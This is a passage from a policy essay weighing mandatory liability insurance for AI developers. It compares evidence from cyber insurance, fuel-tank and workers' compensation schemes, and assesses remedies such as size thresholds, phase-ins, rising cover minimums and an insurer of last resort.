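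Nobody has measured these effects for AI, but the evidence from other industries is fairly reassuring. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that insurance for a site with three to five upgraded fuel tanks costs about $1,000 to $1,500 a year, and few petrol stations would close because of an expense that size. Boomhower found that the Texas oil producers that left when the state required bonds tended to have worse environmental records, so much of that exit was probably efficient. But fuel tanks and oil wells are standard equipment that an inspector can assess quickly. An unfamiliar AI system would cost more to assess, and more of the firms that left might be safe ones.

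Large technology companies could avoid most of the burden by insuring themselves through captives, if the law allowed it. Trout expects smaller competitors to go without cover or pay very high prices. A mandate could then strengthen the largest companies even if lawmakers intended it to restrain them.

Open-weight developers and academic researchers face an additional barrier because they may have no revenue from a model to cover the premium. Suppose a university releases a free model that is worth $10 million a year to its users and causes an average of $1 million in harm a year. The release is clearly worthwhile, but the university earns nothing from it and would have to find $1 million or more for the premium, so it would probably keep the model private. A commercial developer could pass the same premium on to its customers. A government that wants such models to exist could pay part of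 the premium, which is better than exempting them because the insurer would still examine the release.

The objection is weaker when the risk itself is high. An insurer has good reason to charge more for a model that its developer cannot withdraw. If the university's model caused $20 million of harm a year, a premium high enough to prevent its release would be working as intended.

### Whether insurers make firms safer

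Even if cover were cheap and plentiful, it might not prevent accidents. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) bases this objection on the history of cyber insurance. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts to customers that took them.

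The cyber insurance market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff it did little for security. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could record that a company required a second form of identification at login but miss old accounts where it had forgotten to turn this on. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security earned no discount. Brokers and customers also pressed for light assessments, and an insurer that asked too much could lose business to a less demanding competitor.

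Insurers also learned little from their own claims. The lawyers they hired after a breach sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because plaintiffs might use the information. An insurer can reduce its losses by making its customers harder to sue, but this does not help potential victims.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because experts disagree on which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks such as driverless car crashes, which are public and frequent enough to produce good data. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require reports, tests and audits in advance.

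Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on questionnaires alone. Trout also points to workers' compensation. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also changed in those years, so insurers were not solely responsible for the decline.

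The fuel-tank studies are stronger evidence. Besides measuring the fall in Michigan's leaks, Yin and colleagues concluded in a separate study that insurance could make owners take efficient precautions even when fines after a leak, or safety rules backed by fines, did not. This matters because Schwarcz and Wolff would rely on safety rules instead. Boyd's review of American financial responsibility rules for polluters found that, on the whole, they had significantly improved deterrence and cost recovery.

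Insuring a frontier AI model is more like insuring a corporate computer network than a fuel tank, so the record of cyber insurance is the better guide to how a broad mandate would work. Under a mandate, thousands of deployers could still choose the insurer that asked the fewest questions. The requirement might even make this more common, because companies that did not want insurance would look for the cheapest certificate.

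A narrow mandate requiring a few frontier developers to insure against catastrophes avoids some of these problems. An insurer with five customers can send engineers to each of them, and if it is the only seller, they cannot switch to a more lenient one. A separate policy for AI would also let the insurer build expertise that is now scattered across many kinds of insurance. But neither the insurer nor a regulator would know which safeguards prevent a catastrophe. The sensible response is to use both insurance and regulation, and to have the regulator collect the incident reports that insurers' lawyers might prefer to keep private.

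The objection also leaves untouched the other purpose of insurance, which is to pay victims.

### Common repairs and what each gives up

A size threshold exempts small firms from the duty to insure, including the risky start-up in the table as well as the safe one. These firms often cannot pay for the harm they cause, which is the main reason to require insurance. The refrigeration company would fall below almost any revenue threshold. A threshold based on what a system controls would be better, because it would exempt the florist's email assistant but not the agent that runs eleven warehouses.

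For developers, the threshold is often an amount of computing power, which quickly goes out of date. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency roughly triples every year. At that rate, a model that needs a given amount of computing power today could be matched in three years with one twenty-seventh as much. A fixed computing threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Basing the threshold on capabilities instead would avoid this problem, but the requirement would then apply to smaller and smaller teams.

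Delaying the start of an insurance requirement gives insurers time to prepare. The Environmental Protection Agency phased in its deadlines for fuel tanks with small businesses in mind. But people harmed before the deadline may go unpaid, and insurers may not do much work until they believe the deadline is real. They have reason to doubt it, since in July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, six days before they were due to take effect. A delay works better if companies have to report incidents from the first day of the delay, so that insurers have some data when the requirement begins.

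A minimum that rises over time starts at an amount of cover that insurers already sell. A law might require $300 million from frontier developers in the first year and $1 billion by the fifth. Early victims would receive less compensation, and a low limit gives insurers little reason to study catastrophes. If the market grew more slowly than the minimum, developers would be unable to buy the required cover by the third or fourth year, and the duty would amount to a ban. An increase might also never happen if each one needed a new vote, as with the American insurance minimum for lorries. It would be safer to let a regulator raise the minimum each year by as much as insurers can supply, with $1 billion as the target.

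An insurer of last resort takes applicants that ordinary insurers refuse. American states arrange this for motorists, usually by making insurers share the drivers they would otherwise turn down. A similar arrangement for AI would answer the complaint that private companies would decide who may build it. But if the insurer of last resort has to accept everyone, insurers can't make a reckless developer change its behaviour by threatening to refuse cover, and the narrow mandate depends heavily on that threat.

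The insolvency of Michigan's flat-fee fuel-tank fund suggests that the price of cover also matters. An AI insurer of last resort should charge more than the ordinary market and be able to refuse a developer that fails basic safety tests, though the developer should be able to appeal to a regulator. Some developers would be unable to afford this cover, and the government would have to decide openly whether to subsidise them.

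The last remedy suspends the duty to insure when no insurer offers cover. This keeps the duty from becoming an accidental ban and is close to what Faure and Li recommend. But the most dangerous systems could then operate uninsured because every insurer considered them too dangerous. A developer might also gain by telling insurers as little as possible, since their refusals would free it from the duty.

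A regulator can reduce this problem by checking which developers insurers have refused. If insurers refuse every developer, the market has probably failed, and the regulator could lower the minimum to whatever cover is available. If they cover four developers and refuse the fifth, they may know something about the fifth, and it should still have to meet the requirement. If insurers will sell only $300 million of a required $1 billion in cover, developers should still have to buy that amount and provide the other $700 million through a trust, a bank guarantee or an industry pool. A developer that could not do so would need the regulator's permission to continue, so the regulator rather than an insurer would make the final decision.
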